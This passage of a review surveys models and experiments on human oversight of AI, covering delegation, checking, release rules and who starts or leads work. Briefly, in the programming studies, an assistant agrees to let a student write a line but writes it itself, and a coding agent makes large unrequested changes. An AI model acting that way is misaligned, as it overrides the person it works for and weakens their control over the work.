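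With the default values in one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the worker is right 75% of the time, the AI is right 65% of the time, and a success is worth 14 points more to the worker than a failure. The worker therefore gains an expected 10% of 14, or 1.4 points, by doing the task instead of handing it to the AI. A worker who is poor at spotting errors will do the task if the effort subtracts less than 1.4 points and hand it over without checking if it subtracts more. A small change in effort can therefore change the worker's behavior abruptly, even if the worker is not lazy and does not misplace trust in the AI.

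A better AI can therefore lead to worse work. Suppose the effort of doing the task takes 2 points from the worker's payoff and the AI is right only 60% of the time. Doing the task adds 2.1 points, slightly more than the effort takes away, so the worker does it and is right 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 65%, the worker hands the task over, and accuracy falls to 65%. To get back to 75%, the worker would have to catch about 38% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for visible checking makes checked delegation more common, while overestimating the AI's accuracy leads to more unchecked delegation.

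Huang and colleagues also apply the model to a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician was right on 44.7% of them alone and 39.5% with the AI, which was right on 36.8% by itself. From these figures, they use the model to estimate that the clinician detected only 9.3% of the AI's errors. But the gap between 39.5% and 36.8% is a single case. They present the example as an illustration of how to fit the model to data, and 38 cases from one clinician are too little data to support a conclusion about how well clinicians check.

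In practice, reviewers may also check only some outputs. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who look for warning signs, such as a vague citation or a missing calculation, before deciding where to spend their time. Each minute spent on one output delays everything behind it in the queue, so an otherwise worthwhile check may not be worth doing when the queue is long.

### Releasing an answer or passing it to an expert

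An organisation can also make this choice for the worker by setting a rule for which answers an expert must see. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the best rule depends on the expert as well as on how unsure the AI is. The AI should hand over a case when its own expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus whatever is lost by asking. If a question is so obscure that the expert would also be guessing, passing it on wastes the expert's time.

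Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a system in which one AI model answers questions and another scores the answers from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model tries again. A release rule sets the score an answer must reach and the number of attempts allowed, and any question without a passing answer goes to an expert. Before using a rule, the organisation has experts mark a sample of the answers the rule would release. Their method approves only rules whose sample gives strong evidence of an error rate below a chosen limit, then picks the one that releases the most answers.

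The test of the method used 8,495 questions about financial reports and an error limit of 5%. It relied on the dataset's answers and a corrected grading procedure, instead of new expert judgments, to determine correctness.

| Release rule | Questions answered without an expert | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on 1,000 marked answers | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated on 5,000 marked answers | 24.2% | 1.2% |
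| Score of at least 0.95 five times in a row | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Perfect score three times in a row | 1.3% | 0% |

High scores from the second model, even repeated ones, were therefore not enough to keep errors below 5%. The calibrated rules met that limit but left about three quarters of the questions to experts.

For a single rule, 45 correct answers out of 45 would be enough to show an error rate below 5% with 90% confidence. Cho and Sun needed far more marked answers because they tested 30 rules at once and the strictest score threshold let few answers through. With 1,000 marked answers, the method approved no rule in 27 of 30 repetitions, so it sent every question to an expert.

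### How well the assumptions hold

Most of these models assume that the designer knows how often the AI is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the true probability that the user wants help is 0.6 but the AI estimates 0.9. The AI will act and gain nothing on average, whereas asking would have gained 1.4. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), another model of when to involve a human, assumes the AI's error profile is known, but acknowledges that designers generally have to estimate it from data with human-verified answers. Users' impressions may be a poor substitute for such data, since many of Zhou and colleagues' participants considered the shopping task trivial even though agents often failed at it.

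Cho and Sun's method estimates the error rate instead of assuming it, but both AI models have to stay the same between the sample and actual use. An organisation that updates either model would need new evidence.

The calculation for 12 steps also assumed that mistakes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). But *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that language models' accuracy changes over a long task. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), human annotators marked the mistakes in agents' runs. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

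Such clustering makes average accuracy misleading. With the software figures, about 95% of steps are right in the long run, as in the 12-step example, but about 69% of 12-step runs would have no mistakes, compared with 54% if mistakes were independent. A designer who used the average would schedule too many checks.

Zhou and colleagues' model partly allows for this by treating everything after the first mistake as wrong until someone fixes it. That assumption is too pessimistic for software agents. In Rahman and colleagues' data, these agents usually overlooked their own mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the mistakes. The assumption is more accurate for computer use, where agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time.

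The models of asking and checkpoints also assume that the person's answer is right. Suppose that the user in the earlier example wants help with a probability of 0.6 but gives the wrong answer one time in five, perhaps by clicking "yes" out of habit. The average value of asking then drops from 1.4 to about 0.4. Huang and colleagues do allow for missed errors, and in their model more effort catches more of them. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found this pattern in an AI reviewer that could look up lines in company accounts. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. But that was a small, finite search by a machine, and people often miss planted errors even when they check.

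Errors may be hard to see at a checkpoint. The last step looked correct in 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. Even the eight people whose behavior inspired the checkpoint model failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In two hotel bookings, it was unclear whether the agent's choice was wrong. In three *Overcooked* trials, participants saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first mistake, partly because they had expected the agent to correct itself.

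A missed mistake is especially harmful under the checkpoint model, because confirming a step counts as confirming every step before it. If the user misses a mistake from step 3 when checking step 4, and then notices a problem at step 8, the search for the cause will start at step 5.

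## Experiments that vary who starts the help

Under Horvitz's rule, an AI starts helping when the user is likely enough to want help. Experiments on who starts the help mostly use simpler triggers, such as a button the person presses or a timer that starts the AI's help. These triggers are cruder than LookOut's, but they let researchers keep the help the same and change only what starts it.

### A button, a timer and a sliding puzzle

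In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) used Rush Hour, a puzzle in which cars block one another on a six-by-six grid. Each car moves only forward or backward, and the player must move them until a red car can exit on the right. The researchers recruited 66 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups of 22.

One group had no AI. The button group could ask for help at any time and choose how many moves the AI should make. Before each puzzle, the timer group chose how long they could sit idle before the AI stepped in and how many moves it would then make. Selecting or moving a car reset the timer. People in both AI groups could stop the AI partway through its moves.

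Each puzzle came with a budget of $3, which shrank by 1¢ every second and by 5¢ for every AI move. Participants received their average leftover budget as a bonus, so they had to decide when help was worth paying for. They could not have the AI solve all of the hardest puzzle, which takes at least 55 moves. Those moves would use up $2.75, and the other 25¢ would run out after 25 seconds, but the AI would need at least 27.5 seconds at half a second or more per move.

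People wasted fewer moves with either kind of help. Luo and colleagues measured this as precision, the progress made towards the solution divided by the total number of moves. A player who gets 12 moves closer to the solution in 24 moves scores 0.5. The AI always played the shortest solution, so its moves raised precision automatically. The AI groups got no further through the puzzles than the group without AI. They also had less money left, although only the timer group's shortfall was statistically significant (p = 0.049, compared with 0.08 for the button group).

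The button and timer groups differed clearly only in how long they sat idle before help arrived.

| Average | Button | Timer | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI moves in puzzles where the AI helped | 24.2 | 21.1 | 0.30 |
| AI moves each time it helped | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.56 |
| Idle time before help | 4.7 s | 7.3 s | 0.009 |
| Idle time after help | 4.4 s | 5.3 s | 0.16 |
| Rating of the AI's helpfulness (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
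| Rating of the help's quality and sufficiency (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.06 |

People's pauses before pressing the button were typically longer than about 92% of their other pauses in the same puzzle, so most requests seem to have come from people who were stuck. Timer users had even longer to think before help started automatically, because the AI couldn't step in until their chosen limit had passed.

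### What the puzzle experiment can settle

This comparison changes little besides the timing of the help. In both groups, the same program worked out the moves at the same price, and participants chose the amount of help. The total amount of help could still have differed, but the AI helped in a similar share of puzzles, 77 of 110 in the button group and 75 of 109 in the timer group.

Button users still had more control over the number of moves, because they could change it with each request, while timer users had to keep their setting until the next puzzle. The timer also gave the AI only a little initiative, because the AI followed instructions that the user had set a few minutes earlier. The experiment doesn't test an assistant that decides for itself when someone looks stuck, which could badly misjudge the moment.

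Precision and remaining budget were almost the same with the button and the timer (p = 0.98 and 0.96), but these high p-values mean only that no difference was detected, not that the two triggers work equally well. Luo and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a large effect, equivalent to a gap of about 0.9 standard deviations between two groups. In a simple comparison of two groups of 22, a real gap of half a standard deviation would reach significance only a little more than a third of the time. To show that the triggers are equivalent, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

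The timer's better ratings are tentative too. Neither difference in the table was significant without adjustment. Both became significant when the researchers adjusted for how often people used help, or for how far they got in the puzzles. But these are also results of the experiment, so adjusting for them can undo the balance that random assignment creates. When the researchers adjusted for the remaining budget instead, neither was significant. Ratings of the AI's competence, clarity and teamwork did not differ significantly under any of the adjustments.

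The experiment also can't show how well people catch an AI's mistakes, because its AI made none. Several participants still called the AI's moves random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Such suspicion was unfounded here, but it could be useful with an AI that sometimes fails.

### Advice that is sometimes wrong

To test whether the trigger for help affects which errors go uncaught, researchers need an AI that makes errors. Two experiments from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 used one, but both studied advice on single decisions and neither used a language model.

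In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. In the others, it instead suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrates.

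Some participants saw the AI's advice and explanation at once. The researchers compared this with three designs meant to make people think before accepting advice:

- On request, participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button.
- With a delay, they watched a message for 30 seconds that said the AI was processing the image.
- With a first answer, they made their own choice, saw the advice, and could then change their mind.

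Each participant tried two designs, and for some participants one of the two had no AI. The table pools the three designs that held the advice back.

| Choosing which ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice at once | Advice held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed its choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All meals: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

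Holding the advice back reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. On the meals that the AI got wrong, people without any AI still did much better than people with either kind of advice. The benefit was weaker for the full answer, which included the replacement. When the AI's full answer was wrong, people followed it 30% of the time if they saw it at once and 26% of the time if it was held back, not a significant difference.

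Overall accuracy hardly changed even though people caught more of the AI's errors, probably because they also rejected more good advice. Based on the averages in the table, when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its advice at once, but only about 67% of the time if they had to ask or wait. These are rough estimates from rounded figures, and the difference could be due to chance.

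The experiment is limited as evidence about initiative because only the request button lets the person start the help. With the delay, the advice still arrives unasked, but later. The drop in over-reliance comes from pooling the three designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them. The button may have worked because people had to ask, or because they looked at the meal for longer before asking.

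People rated the designs that held advice back as more complex. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though neither difference was significant. Across the experiment, people who trusted the AI more and preferred its design did worse when the AI was wrong. Among people who enjoy effortful thinking, holding the advice back cut over-reliance on the ingredient from 77% to 57%. Among the others, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant. The people who gained most also liked these designs less, so a company that chose a design by user satisfaction might well choose one that lets more errors through.

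A more recent experiment tests the request button more directly. Nair, Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *To Solicit or Not to Solicit?*, found that people who received assistance only on request engaged with it more critically and were less likely to be misled than people who received it unasked. But fewer people may have been misled because those who never asked never saw the bad advice, even if those who did ask were no more careful. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare how people in each group respond to the same wrong advice once they have seen it.

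The kind of mistake may also matter. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) randomly assigned 3,793 adults in the UK and the US to no AI, advice after a click, advice by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect. Participants responded to scenarios that tested four common biases, including the tendency to continue something because of money already spent. AI could reduce bias, but its effect depended on how it gave advice and which bias was tested.

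### Experts who answer before the AI

Buçinca and colleagues studied ordinary people judging meals. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's reading together with the X-ray. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before clicking to reveal the AI's reading, and could then change their answers.

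This changes the order of the two opinions more than who starts the help, since every radiologist received the AI's reading for every image. But it shows what happens when an expert has to form a view before seeing the AI's.

The AI put a red triangle next to any finding that it rated at least 60% likely. Radiologists who saw these flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. The flag's effect is clearest near the 60% threshold, where the triangle appears but the AI's confidence hardly changes.

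| Findings marked as present | AI confidence 55–59%, no flag | AI confidence 60–65%, flag |
|---|---|---|
| AI's reading shown from the start | 20% | 48% |
| Radiologist answered first | 25% | 40% |

The early flags moved radiologists' answers towards the AI's, whether it was right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at findings on which radiologists rarely disagree, so that the correct answer was more certain. When the AI was right about these, radiologists who saw its reading from the start were 96% accurate, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When it was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. With a group of only 19, these gaps could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction as Buçinca and colleagues' results. Across all findings, accuracy was 91% with early advice and 90% with late advice, both below the AI's 94%.

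The radiologists may have been more careful when more was at stake. The order made little difference for flagged findings that would need immediate care. They marked 67% of these as present when the flag came first and 65% when it came later. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

The researchers had expected the extra step to take longer, but both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. One reason may be that radiologists who had already answered gave little attention to the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those that differed from the AI's reading. They said the AI was useful for 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

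Early advice also prompted some checking. When radiologists marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, those who had seen its reading from the start wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, against 6% for those who had answered first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 22% and 9%. So seeing an AI's opinion early may draw experts towards its errors, but also give them a reason to ask for a check when they disagree with it. These numbers are again uncertain, partly because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

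### Unprompted help while programming

While advice on a meal or an X-ray arrives at a natural stopping point, an assistant that starts a conversation may interrupt a programmer mid-thought. Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Assistance or Disruption?* with 18 computer science students, who each built three small Python programs, such as a budget tracker, using three versions of an assistant. All three versions ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023.

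One version responded only to the student's messages and code comments. Another also sent messages and edited the code without being asked. It did so after the student ran the program, finished a block of code, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, highlighted code for 15 seconds, or did nothing for 30 seconds. The last version used the same triggers but added a moving cursor for the AI, a bubble showing what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines of code.

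| Average | Responds only | Starts by itself | Starts by itself, with visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to make sense of each AI response | 34.5 s | 19.8 s | 18.7 s |
| Responses timed, all students | 175 | 364 | 314 |
| Felt disrupted (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Felt aware of the AI's actions (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

Students spent about 15 seconds less on each response from the versions that started by themselves, but they received many more responses. Multiplying the average time per response by the average number of responses gives roughly 5.6 minutes per program for the version that only responded, 6.7 minutes for the one that started by itself, and 5.4 minutes for the one that also showed its activity. This fits the finding that total time, about 17 minutes per program, did not differ significantly. The time saved per response is also less certain than it looks, because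 the statistical test treated more than 850 interactions as independent although they came from only 18 people.

Pu and colleagues recorded 398 times when the assistant started the help. Students used the help in 53% of these cases and ignored or missed it in 35%. The remaining 12% were disruptions, in which students stopped to look at the AI's contribution, found it unhelpful and dismissed or reversed it. Students welcomed help most after pasting several lines or running the program, and least while writing code they had already planned.

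Students disliked the idle trigger because they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing. Yet Rush Hour players gave fairly good ratings to an AI that stepped in after much shorter pauses. This may be because the players set the time limit themselves and knew exactly what would happen when it ran out. The tasks also differ. Players can easily continue from a few correct moves in a puzzle, whereas a programmer has to read and understand an unexpected change to the code.

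Even when the assistant asked first, the student did not always get to choose. One student recalled that the assistant asked which of them should write an import statement, a line that loads existing code. The student offered to write it, and the assistant replied "Great" but wrote the line itself.

Half of the students came to rely on the AI to write the code and shifted to reviewing it. Six worried about depending on it too much or losing control, and several felt that they understood the finished program less well. One said that "the more proactivity there was, the less ownership I felt". These are impressions from interviews, and the researchers didn't test what students understood or plant errors for them to find. Of the 54 programs, 50 passed all the tests, but this doesn't show whether the students could have explained or repaired the code.

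The experiment also does not isolate the effect of who starts the help. The versions that started helping without being asked could also edit code the student had not asked them to change, and they contributed more often. A student who felt disrupted may have objected to the edits, or to how often or when the help came.

### When more initiative also means more help

The amount of help matters in physical work too. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution* (2016), Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues had 18 people arrange objects on a food tray with a two-armed robot. In one condition, the robot moved an object only when the person said "Robot, can you help me?" In another, it acted when progress seemed to have stalled. In the third, it acted whenever it could without getting in the person's way.

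The last two robots both took the initiative, but people felt very differently about them. Thirteen of the 18 people ranked the robot that helped whenever it could first, while 14 ranked the one that waited for signs of trouble last. Some called it lazy or hesitant. It moved only one or two objects per tray, including one that the person was not allowed to reach for. The more active robot moved about half the objects, and so did the robot that waited for requests, which people generally ranked second. So people's preferences seem to have depended on how much the robot contributed as well as who started the help.

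People who had to ask the robot for help also spent more time waiting, and they took longer to finish than people with the most active robot. A few of them had the robot make every move it could, which added to the delay. The robot was easy to supervise in this task because people could see at a glance where an object belonged and whether the robot had put it there. Supervision would be harder if the robot were packing medicine into a closed box, where people couldn't see a mistake.

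Many students don't ask for help at all. In *Should AI Ask First?*, Otmani, Bodonhelyi and colleagues (2026) had 81 people learn about Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, from a 14-minute video. For some, an AI mentor waited for questions. For others, it also sent short prompts at natural breaks, such as the start of a chapter, unless the learner had recently talked to it.

According to *Should AI Ask First?* (2026), a summary by the Technical University of Munich, learners exchanged an average of 10.5 messages with the mentor that sent prompts and 2.9 with the one that waited. Among learners who received prompts, 8.1% never interacted with the mentor, compared with 31.8% of those who didn't. Part of this difference is expected because a prompt invites a reply. But learners with prompts also discussed more topics, attempted more answers and strayed off the subject less.

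Both groups did better on a test after the video than before it, and their gains did not differ significantly. One short session may be too little for extra conversation to affect learning. The people who never asked may also not have needed to. Learners with the prompting mentor felt they had less choice and control over the conversation.

### Workload, ratings and independent thought

Use of help rose in the tutoring experiment, where asking was optional and many people didn't bother, but not in the Rush Hour experiment, where players had money at stake and an obvious sign that they were stuck. Help that the AI starts therefore probably matters most to people who would otherwise overlook it or put off asking.

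There is less evidence that the trigger by itself changes workload. In the Rush Hour experiment, players rated time pressure at 5.4 out of 7 with the button and 5.5 with the timer, and no other measure of workload differed significantly. Some students in Pu and colleagues' experiment said that having to prompt the assistant took more effort, but the time spent writing each message didn't differ significantly between the versions.

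Ratings depend partly on the conditions under which the AI steps in. Timer users liked choosing when the AI would help, while learners who could not choose felt less in control. Preferences also varied within groups. Two people with the button suggested that the AI should step in when they were struggling, and one person with the timer would have preferred a button. Ratings may also depend on whether the AI offers help or provides it without asking. Vignette studies such as *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) make this distinction explicit.

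Whether the person has thought about the problem first may matter more for independent thought than who starts the help. The two are easy to confuse because an AI that starts the help often does so immediately.

| Design | What starts the help | What the person does first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | The AI | Nothing |
| Advice after 30 seconds | The AI | Has time to think |
| Advice after a first answer | The person's answer | Commits to a view |
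| Button | The person | Thinks until they decide to ask |
| Timer set by the user | The AI, on the user's terms | Thinks until the limit passes |

None of these experiments varies who starts the help separately from how long people wait for it. A researcher could do so by having some people request advice and others receive it automatically, and making half of each group wait 30 seconds before seeing it. If over-reliance fell only with the wait, designers could let the AI start the help as long as it gave people time to think. If over-reliance fell only when people had to ask, delaying automatic advice would not be enough.

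More independent thought doesn't always lead to better decisions, because people may reject good advice. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, holding the advice back raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and, by the rough calculation above, lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way however often the AI was wrong, holding advice back would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, accuracy would fall by almost 4 points, though holding advice back might still be worthwhile if the errors people caught were severe.

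## Experiments that vary who leads the work

A programmer who gets an unwanted suggestion can ignore it and go back to their own plan. When an AI leads the work, it makes the plan, and the person may never have made one to go back to. Experiments that vary who leads therefore have to establish which decisions the person still makes and whether the person knows enough about the work to make them well.

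### Partners that lead or follow

In *When Should I Lead or Follow*, Lobo, Koch and colleagues (2024) had 60 people each play Geometry Friends, a cooperative video game, with three AI partners. One led, one followed the player, and one shifted between leading and following.

Players saw the AI partner that followed them as warmer and more collaborative. Some still preferred the one that led because it was fast and worked independently. Lobo and colleagues suggest that AI leadership may suit work that has to be done quickly. The players' reasons make this plausible, but testing it would take an experiment that varies both time pressure and leadership.

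In some systems, people choose when the AI takes the lead and when they take it back. *Understanding Mode Switching in Human-AI Collaboration* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) studies people who switch between guidance, where the AI suggests and the person makes the final decision, and delegation, where the AI acts within limits the person has set. People can delegate too early or take over too late.

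### A search assistant that could steer

We learn little about how leadership affects people's thinking from their preferences in a game. Avula, Choi and Arguello (2022) looked at this more closely in an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effects of System Initiative during Conversational Collaborative Search*. They asked 27 pairs of students to plan three things together: volunteering in Africa, a holiday in South America, and a dinner. The partners sat in separate rooms and talked through the messaging program Slack. They could look things up only by sending requests to an assistant called Max. A reference librarian stood in for the AI as Max, and the students knew this.

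Each pair worked for 15 minutes with each of three versions of Max. The first answered every request with a single web page. The second could also ask questions to clarify a request, such as what price counted as cheap. The third could do both and also steer the task by suggesting options or considerations, either after a request or without being asked.

| Average | Results only | Could clarify | Could also steer |
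|---|---|---|---|
| Felt disrupted (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Aware of partner's activities (1 to 7) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Enjoyed the work (1 to 7) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Considerations discussed | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The task felt easier when Max asked clarifying questions than when it only returned results, and the questions did not significantly increase disruption. They came just after a request, when both students were already waiting for Max. Steering was more disruptive than either alternative and more frustrating than results alone. It also drew students' attention away from each other. When Max could steer, students sent it an average of 8.0 requests, compared with 5.7 when it could only clarify, and they found it harder to keep track of what their partner was doing.

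But with the steering version, the students also discussed more considerations, such as the weather at the destination or whether they could get all the ingredients. Some of Max's interventions corrected plain mistakes. When one pair seemed to think that Nairobi and Kenya were separate destinations, Max explained that Nairobi is Kenya's capital.

Students felt that they had covered less of the relevant information when Max could steer than when it could only clarify (5.0 against 5.6 out of 7). Avula and colleagues think the suggestions made the students realise how much there was to consider. If so, a low rating may partly reflect a better understanding of the problem. But nobody scored the final plans, so the experiment can't show whether the extra considerations led to better choices.

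The steering version also differed from the clarifying version in two ways at once. It gave advice about the task itself, and it could do so uninvited. Students might have minded the advice less if Max had saved it for their next request. Two students also felt spied on, and it is hard to know whether they would have felt the same about software.

Even in this version, the students made every choice, and Max's suggestions changed the plan only if the students read and agreed with them.

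### A copilot and a coding agent

A coding agent takes over much more than that, because it both decides how to do the work and carries it out. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) compared the widely used GitHub Copilot with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The 20 participants were students who used Copilot every week and had never used a coding agent. Each spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on two different tasks of the same type.

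The tasks were harder than those in most earlier studies of programming assistants. Some students fixed a bug in a large code library. Others added a feature, such as a switch that puts any chart in dark mode. A third group collected data from the web and analysed it, for example by building a table of house sales in a town in Hawaii.

| Outcome | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
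| User's time, correct solutions only | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Total time, correct solutions only | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The differences in correctness (p = 0.02) and user time (p = 0.01) were significant. The job took about as long with either tool, but the agent did more of it while the student waited.

Students felt that the agent let them do things they could not have done before and took less mental effort, but they were no more satisfied with it. 55% said they understood Copilot's output better, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). They tended to rate the agent as more competent than a human programmer, but on the whole they preferred to keep using Copilot.

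The agent also changed how students checked the code. They always ran the code themselves with Copilot, but with the agent they tended to ask it to run the code and explain what it had changed, and only occasionally ran the code on their own. Much of their evidence that the code was right therefore came from the agent that had written it. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another complained that it had created ten files with more than a thousand lines each.

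### How much of the gap comes from who leads

The two tools differed in so many ways that the experiment is better evidence about the products than about the effect of who leads. The time figures need the most care because they were measured differently. Chen and colleagues counted the whole Copilot session, but for the agent they counted only the gaps between its last action before each message from the student and its first action afterwards. Those gaps include time spent reading the results and typing the next request, but not time spent watching the agent work or on any final inspection that didn't lead to another message. That inspection is the student's last chance to catch an error, so the 12.5 minutes may understate the effort of using an agent responsibly.

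The average times also cover different people because they leave out students who failed, even after 40 minutes of work. With 20 students, the 25% and 60% success rates correspond to five correct solutions with Copilot and 12 with the agent. Nobody solved either data-analysis task with Copilot, so the two averages come from different mixes of tasks too.

Some of the agent's advantage came from the researchers' preparation. They hosted it in a web application, whereas Copilot users worked on their own computers and had to install the right software before they could run anything, which took one student about eight minutes. Setup is useful work for an agent to take over, but a Copilot user with a prepared computer would save the same time and still lead the work.

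The language models also differed, since the agent always used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose among several models, including that one. Copilot's chat panel also offered an agent mode that selects the files to change and proposes commands for the user to accept, so the AI may have led some of the work in the copilot condition too.

Other features of the design could have affected the result in either direction. Experience with Copilot probably helped students use it more effectively, and people who used agents daily might understand their output better than these beginners did. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, the company that develops OpenHands.

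The bug-fixing and data-analysis tasks came from benchmark problems that OpenHands had failed to solve by itself in an earlier evaluation, so the students probably contributed to the agent's successes. But the size of their contribution is unknown, because the researchers had extended the data-analysis problems and the experiment didn't test the agent alone.

The results apply to the tools of April and May 2025. A stronger agent would probably solve more of these tasks, but students would not necessarily supervise it better. In Huang and colleagues' model, a more accurate AI makes it more tempting to hand over the work unchecked, and a student who finds the agent's code hard to follow has even less reason to check it.

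### An AI that calls on the person

OpenHands users still had to decide what to ask for next. In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) put the AI in charge of the whole workflow and have it call on the person much as an agent calls on a search engine. They argue that people are poor at coordinating complicated work with a capable AI, so the AI should coordinate and ask people for what they do best.

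Before starting, the user answers eight questions about their skills, knowledge, preferences and willingness to delegate. The system turns the answers into a profile. One example describes a traveller who leaves most tasks to the AI but wants to make major decisions herself. The AI then breaks the job into steps and labels each one as its own or as needing the user. It should call on the user for three kinds of reason:

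- The person has an ability that the AI lacks, such as creative judgment or the means to do something in the physical world.
- The person has information that the AI lacks, such as specialist knowledge, private constraints or personal taste.
- The person has authority that the AI lacks, such as responsibility for trading comfort against price, or the right to share personal data.

The AI keeps a list of steps that are finished, in progress or waiting for the user, and asks for approval at the end. In terms of the Lisbon example, it sets the plan, carries out most of the steps and decides when to stop.

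Tang and colleagues tested the system with 32 people. Half planned trips and half outlined stories. Each person did two similar 15-minute tasks. In one they used the AI-led system, and in the other they directed an ordinary chat assistant with the same language model, GPT-4o, and the same travel tools.

| Average | Person leads | AI leads | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan accuracy (0 to 100) | 72.7 | 86.7 | 0.003 |
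| Story quality, AI grader | 58.6 | 68.4 | 0.006 |
| Story win rate, human raters | 37% | 61% | 0.003 |
| Mental effort, stories | 87.9 | 70.6 | 0.016 |

A program scored the travel plans by checking them against constraints such as the budget and the flights in the dataset. For the stories, 20 raters compared outlines in pairs. Mental effort also fell in travel planning, but not significantly (p = 0.08).

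### Was it the leadership or the questions?

These are large gains for a small experiment, and the human ratings of the stories make it less likely that an AI grader just preferred the AI-led style. Tang and colleagues say the conditions differed only in whether the AI could call on the person. But giving the AI that ability also meant giving it the user profile, the division into steps, the running list, and instructions to ask probing questions, challenge ideas, encourage the user and joke with them. The ordinary assistant had no such structured way of questioning the user.

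A person could lead the work and still benefit from the assistant's questions and list. Suppose a chat assistant asked the same questions and kept the same list, but let the traveller choose the next step. If travellers planned equally well with it, the questions and the list would explain the result. If they did worse, the case for letting the AI lead would be stronger.

The travel scores give some reason to suspect that the list helped. Participants worked from written scenarios that stated the budget and preferences, such as a group's liking for American and Mediterranean food. Since they already had this information, discovering their own tastes could not have helped much, but working through the constraints one at a time and keeping track of them probably could have.

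The results also don't fully fit the theory. Tang and colleagues chose travel planning as a task in which AI is strong, so people should have gained most there from handing over the coordination, but the clear drop in mental effort came in story writing. They also present AI leadership as a remedy for the losses in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, where people paired with a stronger AI did worse than the AI alone. The experiment had no condition in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show that AI leadership prevents those losses.

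Participants answered long questionnaires on usability, engagement and collaboration, and the main analysis focuses on the significant results, so the ratings may look more uniformly favourable than they were. This is less of a concern for the differences in plan and story quality, because these were central outcomes and their p-values were small.

Some participants felt "carried along" by the strong guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding light checkpoints. Other users welcomed being led. One said the step-by-step guidance made them more confident in the final plan, and users generally said they had less need to check and rewrite prompts. The average AI-led travel plan still lost about 13 points for broken constraints. Nobody measured whether participants noticed those errors before approving the plan, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was justified.

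### Adding a person to an autonomous run

Another way to study leadership is to compare what an agent produces alone with what a person and an agent produce together. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) did this for travel plans, analyses of data tables, and the sections of research papers that describe earlier studies. The person and the agent shared an editor, and either could send messages or change the work at any time.

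Ninety-nine people worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 for each task. Users preferred the joint result to an agent's solo result in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related work. The 95% confidence interval for related work is 53% to 79%, so the true advantage there could be small.

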